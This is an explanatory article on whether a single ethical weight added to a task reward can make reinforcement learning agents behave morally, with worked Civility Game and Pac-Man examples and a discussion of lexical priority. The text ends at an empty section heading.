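# Can a single numerical weight on ethics make an artificial agent behave morally?

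## Two rewards and one weight

Machine ethics is the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically towards people and other machines. Much recent work in the field uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In a common design, the program receives two rewards, one for progress on its task and one for the moral quality of its actions. The designer multiplies the ethical reward by a fixed number, adds it to the task reward and lets the program maximise the total. Researchers disagree about whether any such number can make the program behave morally and reliably so, and, if one can, how to find it.

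### Reinforcement learning

The agent is the program that learns. At each step, its surroundings are in some state, and the agent takes one of the actions available in that state. The surroundings then pass into a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state.

The Public Civility Game is a small example that is common in this literature. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) describes two agents that travel from home to work every day. Garbage blocks the left agent's way. That agent can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but hurts the other agent if the garbage hits it, or take it to a bin, which is slower but safe for everyone. Only the left agent learns, while the right one follows a fixed routine.

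*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, an earlier paper from the same group (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021), gives numerical rewards for the game. The left agent loses 1 point for every step on the way to its goal and gains 20 points when it gets there.

Most designers make later rewards count for less than earlier ones. They choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives after $t$ steps counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent following it can expect to collect:

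$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The formula uses an expectation because the same policy can, by chance, turn out differently from one run of the task (an episode) to the next. The published values for the Civility Game fit a discount factor of 0.7. An agent that throws the garbage out of its way loses a point on each of three steps and then reaches its goal, so the policy has a value of −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67. One extra step lowers the value to 2.27, and a second lowers it to 0.59.

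An agent rarely has these values in advance. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps a table with an estimate for every action in every state and corrects the estimates as it receives rewards. When there are too many states for a table, as in chess, a neural network produces the estimates. Either way, the agent chooses by comparing one number per action, so adding a second reward creates a problem.

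### Adding the rewards together

The points for travel make up the individual reward, $R_0$, which covers the agent's own task and leaves out ethics. If only those points count, the agent does best by throwing the garbage at the other agent. The ethical reward, $R_e$, is meant to change that. In the 2021 paper, it subtracts 10 points if the left agent throws the garbage at the right one and adds 10 if the left agent pushes the garbage into the bin. The paper defines the penalty and the bonus as separate functions but shows that one weight can serve for both, so we can treat them here as one reward.

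Other designers build the ethical reward differently. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) uses only penalties. Its agents play the survival game Craftax, where the game's own score is the individual reward, and lose 10 points for each violation, such as killing a harmless cow in one scenario or cutting more wood than allowed in another. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes AJAR, a framework in which a separate component judges the agent's conduct against a chosen moral value, turns the verdict into a number and combines it with the reward for the main task.

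With two rewards, each policy has a pair of values, the individual value followed by the ethical one. The 2021 paper identifies three policies worth considering in the Civility Game. Under the policy named Unethical, the agent throws the garbage away without regard for its neighbour, for a value of (4.67, −10). Under Regimented, it avoids hitting the neighbour but does not use the bin, for (2.27, 0). Under Ethical, it takes the garbage to the bin, for (0.59, 2.4). The bonus of 10 is discounted to 2.4 because it arrives four steps into the journey.

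No policy here is best on both counts, so "maximise the reward" is not yet an instruction that an agent can follow. Linear scalarisation makes it one by turning the two rewards into a weighted sum:

$$R = R_0 + w R_e$$

The number $w$ is the ethical weight. The individual reward keeps a weight of 1 without loss of generality, since doubling both weights would double every total and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The method is attractive because a single reward lets a designer use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, without special machinery for several objectives.

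The same method works for more than two rewards. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon imagine a self-driving car whose passenger has a bad back, a small budget and plenty of time. The passenger therefore gives weights of 0.1 to speed, 0.5 to saving money and 0.4 to comfort. At a speed bump, braking earns rewards of (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) and accelerating earns (5, −0.2, −1). The weighted sums are 1 and 0, so the car brakes. If a passenger in a hurry chose weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the sums would be −0.07 for braking and 3.88 for accelerating, so the same car would accelerate at the same bump.

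Sums and averages are linear, so it makes no difference whether the designer weights the rewards at every step or weights the two totals at the end. The weighted value of a policy is simply $V_0 + wV_e$, and anyone who has the pairs can work out which policy a given weight will favour:

| Policy | Value (individual, ethical) | Sum at w = 0.1 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
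| Unethical | (4.67, −10) | **3.67** | −0.33 | −5.33 |
| Regimented | (2.27, 0) | 2.27 | **2.27** | 2.27 |
| Ethical | (0.59, 2.4) | 0.83 | 1.79 | **2.99** |

At a weight of 0.1 the agent does best by throwing the garbage at its neighbour (the Unethical policy), at 0.5 by sparing the neighbour but ignoring the bin (Regimented), and at 1 by using the bin (Ethical). The best policy changes at the weights where two policies have equal sums. Unethical and Regimented tie at 0.24, because 4.67 − 10 × 0.24 = 2.27, and Regimented and Ethical tie at 0.7.

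### The Pareto front and the convex hull

Some policies are not worth considering at any weight. Suppose an agent in the Civility Game spared its neighbour but dawdled, so that its policy had a value of (1.5, 0). Regimented matches that policy on ethics and beats it on the task, so nobody who cares only about these two rewards has a reason to choose the slower policy. Regimented Pareto-dominates it, meaning that Regimented is at least as good on every reward and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, where improving on one reward means losing on the other. All three policies in the table are on the front.

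In this literature, the convex hull is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of positive weights. (In geometry, the hull is a filled-in shape. Deschamps and colleagues work with a close relative that they call a convex coverage set.) Suppose each policy is a point on a chart, with individual value on the horizontal axis and ethical value on the vertical axis. Policies with the same weighted sum then lie on a straight line of slope −1/$w$. If that line moves up and to the right without changing slope, the last policy it touches is the one the weight selects. A larger weight makes the line flatter, so ethical value matters more.

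The Pareto front includes every policy on the hull and can include others. For example, a fourth policy with values (1.2, 1.0) would be on the front, since none of the three in the table dominates it, but not on the hull, since at every weight either Regimented or Ethical would have a higher weighted sum.

Designers who want the agent to put ethics first are looking for the ethical-optimal policy, the one that gets the highest individual reward among those that get the highest possible ethical reward. In the Civility Game, that is the Ethical policy, which gets a modest 0.59 for the journey.

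### Where the dispute began

The objection to the weighted sum predates the attempt to prove that it works. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) found that ethical, legal and safety-based proposals for constraining AI systems all require decisions to take account of several factors that may conflict. They argued that such proposals can be written as utility functions, but that the usual rule of maximising the expected value of a single utility doesn't support these decisions well enough. They recommended keeping the utilities separate as a vector and choosing actions by a non-linear rule, which excludes a weighted sum because it is linear.

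Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar took up one part of that complaint, that under a linear sum the behaviour an agent learns depends heavily on the relative scale of the individual rewards. In the Civility Game, the agent takes the garbage to the bin once the ethical weight exceeds 0.7. If the designer had made the travel rewards ten times as large, the weight would have to exceed 7. They conceded that this matters most where an agent must satisfy the ethical objective completely, and borrowed the example of a robot that is sent to buy something and should never decide to steal it. They also observed that earlier work with weighted sums did not guarantee that the agent would learn to behave ethically. They provided a guarantee by proving that a large enough weight always exists under stated conditions, chiefly that ethical behaviour is possible in the environment.

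The two groups share more than the quarrel suggests. Both describe the problem with several separate rewards, and both regard a weight picked by feel as unsafe. They part over the next step, which the Spanish group calls ethical embedding: the passage from separate rewards to something an agent can learn from. (The step before it, reward specification, means writing the moral knowledge down as rewards in the first place, and the 2021 paper takes that as already done.)

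Work has continued on both sides. Vamplew and Foale (2021) argued more broadly that models of intelligence should use vector-valued rewards. Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, again questioned whether a single scalar reward can align an agent adequately. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extended the approach to agents that must respect several moral values at once.

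How much this matters depends partly on how many designs use two rewards. For *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched seven databases for work published before January 2024 and kept the relevant papers from 605 candidates. Their tables list 22 papers that try to produce ethical behaviour by changing the reward function, 8 that change the policy function, and 13 that use multi-objective reinforcement learning. The review gives the total number of papers as 62 in one place and 48 in another, so the 13 make up between a fifth and a little over a quarter. The reviewers treat the use of multi-objective methods as one of the main trends in the field and label it "Ethical RL is Multi-Objective RL".

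These counts are a rough guide to how common the fixed weight is. A multi-objective method need not add its rewards together, although Singh and colleagues report that most such systems do use a linear sum with weights chosen by hand. A designer who writes a penalty into a single reward has also chosen a weight, whether or not the paper mentions one. The review also found that research teams rarely share test environments and usually compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics. The four papers that use the Civility Game, for example, all come from one team. Different ways of handling the two rewards have therefore rarely been compared in the same environment.

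### Four positions

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep the weighted sum and compute, for each environment, a weight above which only ethical-optimal policies maximise it. Others give ethics lexical priority, so the individual reward counts only between options that tie on the ethical one. Singh and colleagues set a violation budget, a number of violations that the agent should not exceed, and apply it to each episode separately so that clean episodes cannot offset a bad one. Some reject any fixed weight, however a designer chooses it, arguing that one constant cannot represent everything a moral judgement has to take into account.

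## The case for one computed weight

The Spanish group argues for a single weight on the grounds that a designer can calculate it before the agent learns anything. In *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, a doctoral thesis that collects several of the group's papers, Rodríguez Soto (2023) objects that designers usually discover whether an agent behaves ethically only after they have trained it. The group's first attempt had the same weakness. In 2020 they added the ethical reward to the agents' other reward in the Civility Game, in effect giving it a weight of 1. The agents learned to put all the garbage in the bin, but the method did not guarantee that the same sum would work anywhere else.

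Ethical embedding, as the group now practises it, calculates the sum instead of relying on luck. The designer adjusts the reward and leaves the learning algorithm alone, so that an agent that only maximises its total reward will behave ethically. Rodríguez Soto compares this to mechanism design, the branch of economics that sets the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a desired outcome. With this method, the simplest algorithms are good enough, and the designer can also cover agents built by other people, whose preferences and algorithms the designer cannot change.

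### From a moral value to a reward

The calculation needs an ethical reward, and the thesis describes how to write one. A moral value, such as civility, consists of a list of norms and an evaluation function $E$. Each norm prohibits, permits or obliges an action, and $E$ scores actions from −1 (the action strongly demotes the value) to 1 (it strongly promotes it). The norms and scores have to be consistent, so a prohibited action must have a negative score and an obligatory action must have a score of zero or higher.

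The recipe has two parts because of what philosophers call supererogatory acts, which are good but not required. Charity is a common example. A list of norms cannot distinguish a charitable act from a neutral one, since it permits both, while a scale from bad to good does not show where duty ends. The ethical reward therefore combines a penalty for broken norms with a bonus for praiseworthy acts:

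$$R_e(s,a) = -\,(\text{number of norms that action } a \text{ breaks in state } s) + \max(0, E(a))$$

An agent can break a norm by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory. In the Civility Game, one norm prohibits throwing the garbage at the neighbour, so doing that costs 1 point. Taking the garbage to the bin has an evaluation of 1 and earns 1 point. Throwing it aside when nobody is in the way earns nothing, because it is permitted but not praiseworthy.

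The formula discards some of the moral information that went into it. Negative evaluations do not affect the reward, so a blameworthy but permitted act scores 0. The group chose this to avoid restricting the agent further. Every broken norm subtracts exactly 1 point, however serious the breach.

A policy is ethical, in the group's sense, if it never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as any policy can. If $V_N$ is the expected total of the penalties and $V_E$ the expected total of the bonuses, an ethical policy π satisfies

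$$V_N^{\pi} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad V_E^{\pi} = \max_{\rho} V_E^{\rho}$$

where ρ ranges over all policies. The ethical-optimal policy is then the ethical policy with the highest individual value.

The definition keeps penalties and bonuses separate so that good deeds cannot make up for broken norms. The reward adds them together, however, which lets good deeds offset violations. Suppose the best law-abiding policy earned 1 point of praise, while a policy that broke one norm earned 3 and lost 1 as a penalty. The totals would be 1 and 2, so an agent maximising the ethical reward would break the norm. No policy in this example is ethical, because none does best on both penalties and bonuses. The group rules out such cases by assuming that at least one ethical policy exists, which they link to the philosophical principle that "ought implies can". An ethical policy does at least as well as any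 other on both penalties and bonuses, so no other policy can have a higher total.

### Deriving the threshold

Rodríguez Soto introduces the calculation with a simplified Civility Game. Reaching the goal quickly is worth 10 points and reaching it slowly 5. Using the bin earns 1 ethical point and throwing the garbage at the neighbour loses 1. The agent prefers the bin if

$$5 + w > 10 - w$$

which holds for any weight above 2.5. By using the bin, the agent gives up 5 individual points and gains 2 ethical ones, so each ethical point has to be worth more than 2.5 individual points.

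The general case works the same way. Let the ethical-optimal policy have the values $(V_0^*, V_e^*)$, and let some policy that is not ethical have the values $(V_0, V_e)$. The ethical-optimal policy has the higher weighted sum when

$$V_0^* + wV_e^* > V_0 + wV_e$$

Since $V_e^*$ is greater than $V_e$, we can rearrange this to

$$w > \frac{V_0 - V_0^*}{V_e^* - V_e}$$

The numerator of the ratio is the individual value that the agent loses by behaving ethically, and the denominator is the ethical value that it gains. If the rival policy earns no more than the ethical-optimal policy on the task, any positive weight is enough. Otherwise, the weight has to exceed the ratio. For the ethical-optimal policy to beat every rival, the weight has to exceed the largest of these ratios, which is the threshold weight.

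The threshold is finite when the numbers of states and actions are finite. There are then only finitely many deterministic policies (policies that always choose the same action in the same state), and the threshold is the largest of finitely many finite ratios. Without that restriction it could be infinite, if there were rivals whose ethical value came closer and closer to the best while their individual value stayed well ahead. Policies that choose at random can come arbitrarily close to the best ethical value even in the finite case, but they do not raise the threshold. For any single reward, some deterministic policy is always among the best, and a random policy can tie with it only by choosing among actions that are already optimal.

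*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* proves in the same way that such a weight exists. If an unethical policy is optimal at some weight, a larger weight will make it worse than an ethical one. If the designer raises the weight enough for the unethical policy that needs the largest increase, every other unethical policy will also be worse than an ethical one.

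The ethical-optimal policy is always on the convex hull, so it escapes a standard objection to weighted sums, which is that they can never select a policy that is on the Pareto front but not on the hull. On the chart described earlier, it is the highest point, or the furthest right of the highest points if there are several, so a nearly flat line coming down from above touches it first. The proof in the thesis is algebraic, with weights of $1-w$ on the individual reward and $w$ on the ethical one. A more profitable unethical policy scores higher at $w=0$, the ethical-optimal policy scores higher at $w=1$, and the difference between their scores is linear in $w$, so it crosses zero exactly once.

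The algorithm does not need to compare every policy. It first computes the convex hull with Convex Hull Value Iteration, a 2008 method by Barrett and Narayanan that extends a standard planning procedure from one reward to several. It then selects the two policies on the hull with the highest ethical values, the better of which is ethical-optimal. It solves for the weight at which the two policies' sums are equal, and the designer chooses a weight slightly above that.

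Two policies are enough because, as the weight rises, the best policy moves up the hull from one corner to the next. The last policy to be best before the ethical-optimal one is therefore its immediate neighbour. Most of the computing time goes into the hull itself. For a hull with $n$ policies, computing it takes on the order of $n \log n$ times as long as solving the same problem with one reward. The 2021 paper reduces this time somewhat by computing only the part of the hull that this kind of weight can reach. It also requires the ethical-optimal policy to be best from every state, not only from the start, so each combination of state and policy adds an inequality to check.

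### The Civility Game again

The thesis applies the algorithm to a version of the Civility Game that differs slightly from the one in the previous section. The ethical rewards are 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10, and the neighbour has a 50% chance of standing still at the beginning. The hull again has three policies:

| Policy | Value (individual, ethical) | Best for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unethical | (4.67, −0.5) | 0 to 5.2 |
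| Regimented | (1.43, 0.12) | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical | (0.59, 0.24) | above 7 |

The Ethical and Regimented policies have the two highest ethical values. An agent that chooses Ethical over Regimented loses 1.43 − 0.59 = 0.84 of individual value and gains 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12 of ethical value, so the threshold weight is 0.84/0.12 = 7. Ethical overtakes the Unethical policy at a lower weight, 4.08/0.74, or about 5.5. At a weight of 6, Ethical therefore does better than throwing the garbage at the neighbour, but Regimented does better still.

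The threshold was 0.7 in the earlier version. It rose tenfold only because the ethical rewards are smaller, although the Regimented policy's values also changed. Its new values, (1.43, 0.12), are exactly halfway between its old values, (2.27, 0), and the Ethical policy's values, (0.59, 0.24). This suggests that the agent now uses the bin in only half of its journeys. Mixing in the Ethical policy halves both the individual loss and the ethical gain, so their ratio stays the same.

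The thesis then trains an agent with Q-learning, using a learning rate of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.7. After 5,000 iterations the agent has learned the Ethical policy, and its values settle in fewer than 1,500 episodes. However, the published figures don't quite match. The calculation gives a weight of 7.1, but the text reports a weight of 0.71 and a final ethical value of 2.4 for the run. Both numbers belong to the older version of the game, which had ethical rewards of 10. With ethical rewards of 1, a weight of 0.71 would make the Unethical policy best, at about 4.3 against 0.8. The figures for the run probably come from the earlier paper. The error doesn't affect the theorem, but it shows that a weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards it multiplies.

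Rodríguez Soto also reports a case study with a less artificial task. A conversational agent conducts surveys during a game and tries to get as much information as it can, but it also receives the ethical reward for asking questions respectfully. In the environment the algorithm produced, the agent learned to behave ethically while still pursuing its survey.

### The reply to the charge of sensitivity

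Vamplew and colleagues objected that behaviour under a weighted sum depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The Spanish group's best reply is that this dependence ends once the weight passes the threshold. In the Civility Game, weights of 7.1, 70 and 7,000 all give the same optimal policies, so a designer only needs to choose a weight that is large enough.

Under the theorem, overestimating the weight does no harm. Suppose a cautious designer divided the largest individual loss on the hull, 4.08, by the smallest ethical gain, 0.12, although the two belong to different rivals. The resulting weight, 34, is nearly five times the true threshold but selects the same policy. Scale still matters, because the designer has to recalculate the weight if someone later rescales the travel rewards, but the calculation now accounts for its effect on the outcome explicitly.

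The reply changes what the weight means. Below the threshold, the weight is an exchange rate between ethical and individual reward. Above it, the exact number has no such moral meaning. It is just high enough that giving up ethical reward for individual reward never increases the total in this environment. The agent then behaves as if ethics had strict priority, although the reward it maximises is an ordinary sum.

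The group still chooses the lowest weight that works, to keep the new environment as close as possible to the original. At a weight of 7.1, the Ethical policy scores about 2.29 and the Regimented policy about 2.28, which leaves little room for error.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem applies only if an ethical policy exists, and in many real settings one may not. If every way of doing the task carries some small risk of breaking a norm, and doing nothing also breaks a norm, no policy has a penalty total of exactly zero. The 2021 definition is less strict than the one in the thesis because it requires only the smallest possible penalty. Even so, a single policy must have both the smallest penalty and the most praise.

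The guarantee also depends on the ethical reward, which the theorem takes as given. If the designer forgot to prohibit something harmful, the agent may do it at any weight. The reward may also give the same penalty to two wrongs that aren't equally bad. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) discusses duties that apply only once another duty has been broken, such as the duty to apologise for breaking a promise. Under the paper's own reward, an agent that breaks its promise and apologises can get the same penalty as one that breaks it and doesn't. Changing the weight can't correct this, because the weight multiplies both penalties by the same number.

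The group sets moral dilemmas aside by assuming that the norms never contradict each other. They justify this with an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a human would. This is reasonable when the options are evenly balanced, but norms also conflict when one option is clearly better. In Neufeld's example, a parent breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital, and most people would say that the parent should. An agent could reach that answer only if the designer had written the exception into the norm, or had ranked the two norms, as Neufeld's system allows.

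Even with a perfect reward, the agent has to find the optimal policy. Q-learning with a table will find it, given enough training. Rodríguez Soto limits the thesis to such methods because no deep reinforcement learning algorithm (one that uses a neural network in place of the table) has been proven to reach an optimal policy. In a problem too large for a table, a designer could still raise the weight and retrain until the violations stop. But the evidence would again come from watching the trained agent, which the theorem was supposed to improve on.

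Another difficulty concerns the method's usefulness more than its validity. Convex Hull Value Iteration is a planning method, so the designer has to know how likely each action is to lead to each new state. The calculation also finds the ethical-optimal policy while computing the weight, so the designer could install that policy directly and skip the training. The method may still be useful for agents built by other people, because the designer may control the environment and its rewards without being able to choose the agent's policy. That use is narrower than "making an agent ethical", and it assumes that the outside agent maximises the reward the designer sets.

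### Several agents

With more than one learning agent, the threshold is harder to define. The value of an agent's policy depends on what the others do, so a weight that is high enough today might be too low once the others change their behaviour. The Spanish group therefore looks for a weight at which ethical behaviour is a dominant policy for each agent, meaning the agent's best choice whatever the others do. An agent can learn a dominant policy without keeping track of the other agents.

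Their procedure splits the problem into single-agent problems twice, first to find the joint behaviour they want, in which every agent follows an ethical policy, and then to find the ethical weight that makes this behaviour the best choice for each agent. The guarantee holds only in environments where the shared ethical goal does not need everyone's help. For instance, if somebody is drowning in a pond, only some of the passers-by need to attempt a rescue.

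The group tested the procedure on the Ethical Gathering Game, in which agents collect apples to survive but are not equally good at it. Agents can leave apples in a donation box or take them from it, and the moral value is beneficence. An agent violates a moral requirement if, for example, it takes donations when it is already wealthy. Each agent learned separately by Q-learning. The agents learned when to give and when to take, which made up for their unequal abilities and ensured that all of them survived. This extends the theorem in an important direction, although the group again designed the environment itself and kept it small.

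### A comparison in Pac-Man

Neufeld, at the Vienna University of Technology, ran a test from outside the group. If a sufficient weight amounts to strict priority, an agent with that weight should behave like an agent with the priority built in. Neufeld trained both kinds on a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man.

The game takes place on a grid of five squares by three, with one ghost that moves at random. Pac-Man gets 500 points for eating all 11 food pellets, loses 500 if the ghost eats him, and loses 1 point at every step. If he eats a power pellet, the ghost turns blue and he can eat it for another 200 points. The ethical objective forbids eating the blue ghost through three rules: Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. At each step, a program called a normative supervisor passes these rules and the state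 of the game to a theorem prover. If the prover derives that the chosen action is forbidden, the agent receives a fixed penalty.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are ethical, since doubling it doubles every policy's ethical value and leaves their order unchanged. The weight still has to suit the penalty, because the weighted sum contains only the product of the two, so halving the penalty doubles the threshold for the weight. Neufeld refers to the Spanish group's theorem and algorithm for choosing the weight.

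One agent kept separate estimates for the two rewards and chose the action with the highest weighted sum. The other used thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which finds the actions with the best ethical estimates and chooses the one among them with the best individual estimate. This method ignores ethical value above a set threshold, but here the threshold was 0, the highest possible ethical value, so ethics came first. Both agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games, alongside an ordinary Q-learning agent with no ethical reward. In a second round of tests, the supervisor also blocked forbidden actions during play.

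| Agent | Supervisor blocks actions | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | 0.851 | 68.5% | 441.71 |
| Q-learning | yes | 0.0 | 46.6% | 25.22 |
| Weighted sum | no | 0.142 | 82.0% | 433.74 |
| Weighted sum | yes | 0.001 | 86.3% | 448.23 |
| Thresholded ordering | no | 0.142 | 82.0% | 433.74 |
| Thresholded ordering | yes | 0.001 | 86.3% | 448.23 |

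The weighted and thresholded agents had identical results, and Neufeld concludes that they learned the same policy. When Neufeld added a rule that explicitly permitted eating the blue ghost, both agents' results exactly matched those of ordinary Q-learning. This is good evidence that a weight can reproduce strict priority in a small problem.

The result is weaker evidence that either method makes an agent ethical. Both agents still ate a ghost in roughly one game out of seven. They could have avoided nearly all of these violations, because the same agents ate almost no ghosts, and won slightly more often, when the supervisor blocked forbidden moves. So neither agent had found an ethical policy after 9,000 games. The weight did not cause this, since the agent with built-in priority did no better. The problem is the assumption that the learner finds the optimum, which failed even on a grid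 of fifteen squares.

Neufeld also tried a larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost. It had too many states for a table, so the agents estimated values from a few features of the game, such as the number of ghosts within one step. After 300 training games, the weighted agent won 91.9% of its tests and ate 0.019 blue and 0.015 orange ghosts per game. An ordinary agent won 90.8% and ate more than 0.8 of each. The weighted sum did much better here than on the small grid.

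Even with a correct ethical reward, the weighted agent could fail to learn a rule if its features left out a distinction the rule relied on. When Neufeld permitted eating the blue ghost but not the orange one, the agent continued to avoid both, because its features did not distinguish between colours. With separate features for the two ghosts, it ate 0.813 blue and 0.020 orange ghosts per game.

In the larger maze the thresholded agent stayed where it started, because an agent that never moves cannot eat a ghost. The weighted agent played well, but the theorem makes this hard to count as a win for the weighted sum. If it was possible to play without risking a violation, for instance by leaving the power pellets alone, then the thresholded agent had learned badly. If it was not possible, standing still was the ethical-optimal policy by the group's own definition, and the weighted agent played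 well only because its weight was below the threshold or its estimates were wrong.

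## The case for giving ethics strict priority

A large enough weight makes an agent behave as if ethics came first. Some researchers prefer to write that priority into the agent's goal, as Neufeld did for one of the Pac-Man agents, so that no amount of individual reward can make up for a loss of ethical reward. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like a dictionary, in which the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. Policy π ranks above policy ρ when

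$$V_e^{\pi} > V_e^{\rho}, \quad\text{or}\quad V_e^{\pi} = V_e^{\rho} \text{ and } V_0^{\pi} > V_0^{\rho}$$

In philosophy, the term goes back to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls ranked a principle of equal basic liberties above a principle about social and economic inequality, so a society may not give up basic liberties to become richer, however large the gain. Theories with several principles usually leave people to balance them by intuition, and Rawls was trying to avoid this. If liberty always comes first, nobody has to decide how much money a liberty is worth.

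Rawls held that a principle can take strict priority over another only if it makes definite demands that a society can fully meet. Otherwise the lower principle would never come into play. Equal liberty can come first because a society can achieve it, but a principle of maximizing happiness could not, since there would nearly always be more happiness to produce. Similarly, an artificial agent can usually obey a rule against stealing and still do its job, but an agent told to collect as much ethical reward as possible may never do its job.

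Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, says that one requirement has lexical priority over another if a single violation of the first is worse than any number of violations of the second. His main example is that nobody should kill an innocent person to spare others mild headaches, however many people have them. He also cites stricter views, such as Kant's apparent belief that one may never lie, even to protect somebody from harm. Smith aims to show that decision theory can describe these priorities, and he does not argue that any of them is correct.

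A weighted sum cannot fully describe the view that a robot should never steal, whatever the reward, because at any finite weight a large enough reward would make stealing the better choice. In the first version of the Civility Game, at a weight of 1, the Ethical policy has a weighted sum of 2.99 and the Unethical policy has −5.33. A bonus of more than 8.32 points for throwing the garbage at a neighbour would therefore make throwing it the better policy. At a weight of 1,000, the bonus would have to exceed about 12,396 points.

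### When a weight can replace an ordering

When the list of policies is finite, a large enough weight on ethics ranks them all in the same order as strict priority does. In the Civility Game, any weight above 0.7 ranks Ethical first, Regimented second and Unethical third, which is also their order by ethical value.

This stops being true if the agent may choose at random. Suppose it uses the bin on 81% of its journeys and throws the garbage at its neighbour on the other 19%. Its values are about (1.37, 0.04), so the lexical ordering puts it above Regimented, whose values are (2.27, 0). A weighted sum gives the same ranking only if the weight is above about 21. If the agent uses the bin on 80.7% of journeys, the weight must be above about 131, and the required weight grows without limit as the ethical value approaches zero. No single weight ranks all the random policies correctly, although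 any weight above 0.7 still selects the right policy as best.

Even when ethics has strict priority, an agent that hits its neighbour on about one journey in five ranks above an agent that never does, because good deeds can still offset violations in the ethical reward.

When an agent can choose from a continuous range of actions, a weight may fail to select even the best one. Imagine a robot that can take a short cut across a flower bed. Damaging a fraction $r$ of the bed costs $r$ ethical points and saves $\sqrt{r}$ individual points, so the first bit of damage saves the most time. The weighted sum is

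$$\sqrt{r} - wr$$

and it is highest at $r = 1/(4w^2)$. With a weight of 10, the robot damages 1/400 of the bed, and with a weight of 100, it damages 1/40,000. Under strict priority it would stay off the flowers, but no finite weight gives that result.

In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu proved the more general result that no real-valued function, weighted sum or not, can represent a lexical ordering over a continuum of options. Suppose that ethical value can be any number $x$ between 0 and 1, that individual value is 0 or 1, and that a function $u$ gives higher-ranked pairs higher numbers. For every $x$, the gap between $u(x,0)$ and $u(x,1)$ contains a rational number. The gaps for different values of $x$ do not overlap, because a pair with a higher $x$ always ranks above a pair with a lower one. Each $x$ would therefore have its own rational number, which is impossible because there are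 uncountably many values of $x$ and only countably many rational numbers.

### The axiom that strict priority gives up

The usual argument for a single number comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a single utility. Completeness requires a person to be able to compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if $p$ is at least as good as $q$ and $q$ is at least as good as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. Continuity requires that if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ at least as good as $r$, then some probability α makes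 a mixture of the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one:

$$\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \approx q$$

Lexical priority is incompatible with continuity. Let $p$ be a successful delivery, $q$ a failed delivery that harms nobody, and $r$ a death. Continuity requires some mixture of $p$ and $r$ to be exactly as good as $q$. But if avoiding death has strict priority, any mixture with some chance of death is worse than $q$, and the mixture with no chance of death is simply $p$, which is better than $q$.

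In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfying the other three axioms, but not necessarily continuity, still amount to maximising expected utility. Each outcome's utility is then a list of numbers, and the lists are compared in dictionary order, so a later number matters only when all the earlier ones tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to agents that make a series of decisions. It assumes that past events do not affect preferences about the future, and proves that the agent's goal then takes the form of a list of rewards in order of priority.

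Hausner's theorem does not fix the length of the list, so Shakerinava and colleagues look for a simple condition under which it has two entries. They suppose that one outcome, $o^\dagger$, is so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe lottery. For all safe lotteries $p$ and $q$ and every probability ε above zero,

$$\varepsilon o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)p \prec q$$

They call this axiom Safety First. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, each safe outcome has utility $(0, u)$, where $u$ is an ordinary utility, and the catastrophe has utility $(-1, 0)$. The first entry of a lottery's expected utility is then minus the probability of catastrophe. An agent therefore prefers the lottery with the lower probability of catastrophe, and compares the second entries only if those probabilities are equal.

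Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that even when an agent gives up continuity, a finite problem with discounting has a single policy without randomness that is best from every starting state, as in problems with one reward. If a designer instead maximises one reward subject to a limit on another, the best policy may have to choose at random and may depend on where the agent starts. The proof requires a discount on every entry, but the Safety First construction does not discount the probability of catastrophe, so that case needs a further argument.

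The same authors concede that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody should trade off, and that these may be uncommon in practice. They also accept that a single reward may be enough for a particular task if the environment is known and fixed, so their result is compatible with the Spanish group's theorem. A preference meant to hold in every environment needs two numbers, but a designer who fully knows one finite environment can combine them into one with a weight.

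### How agents learn from ranked rewards

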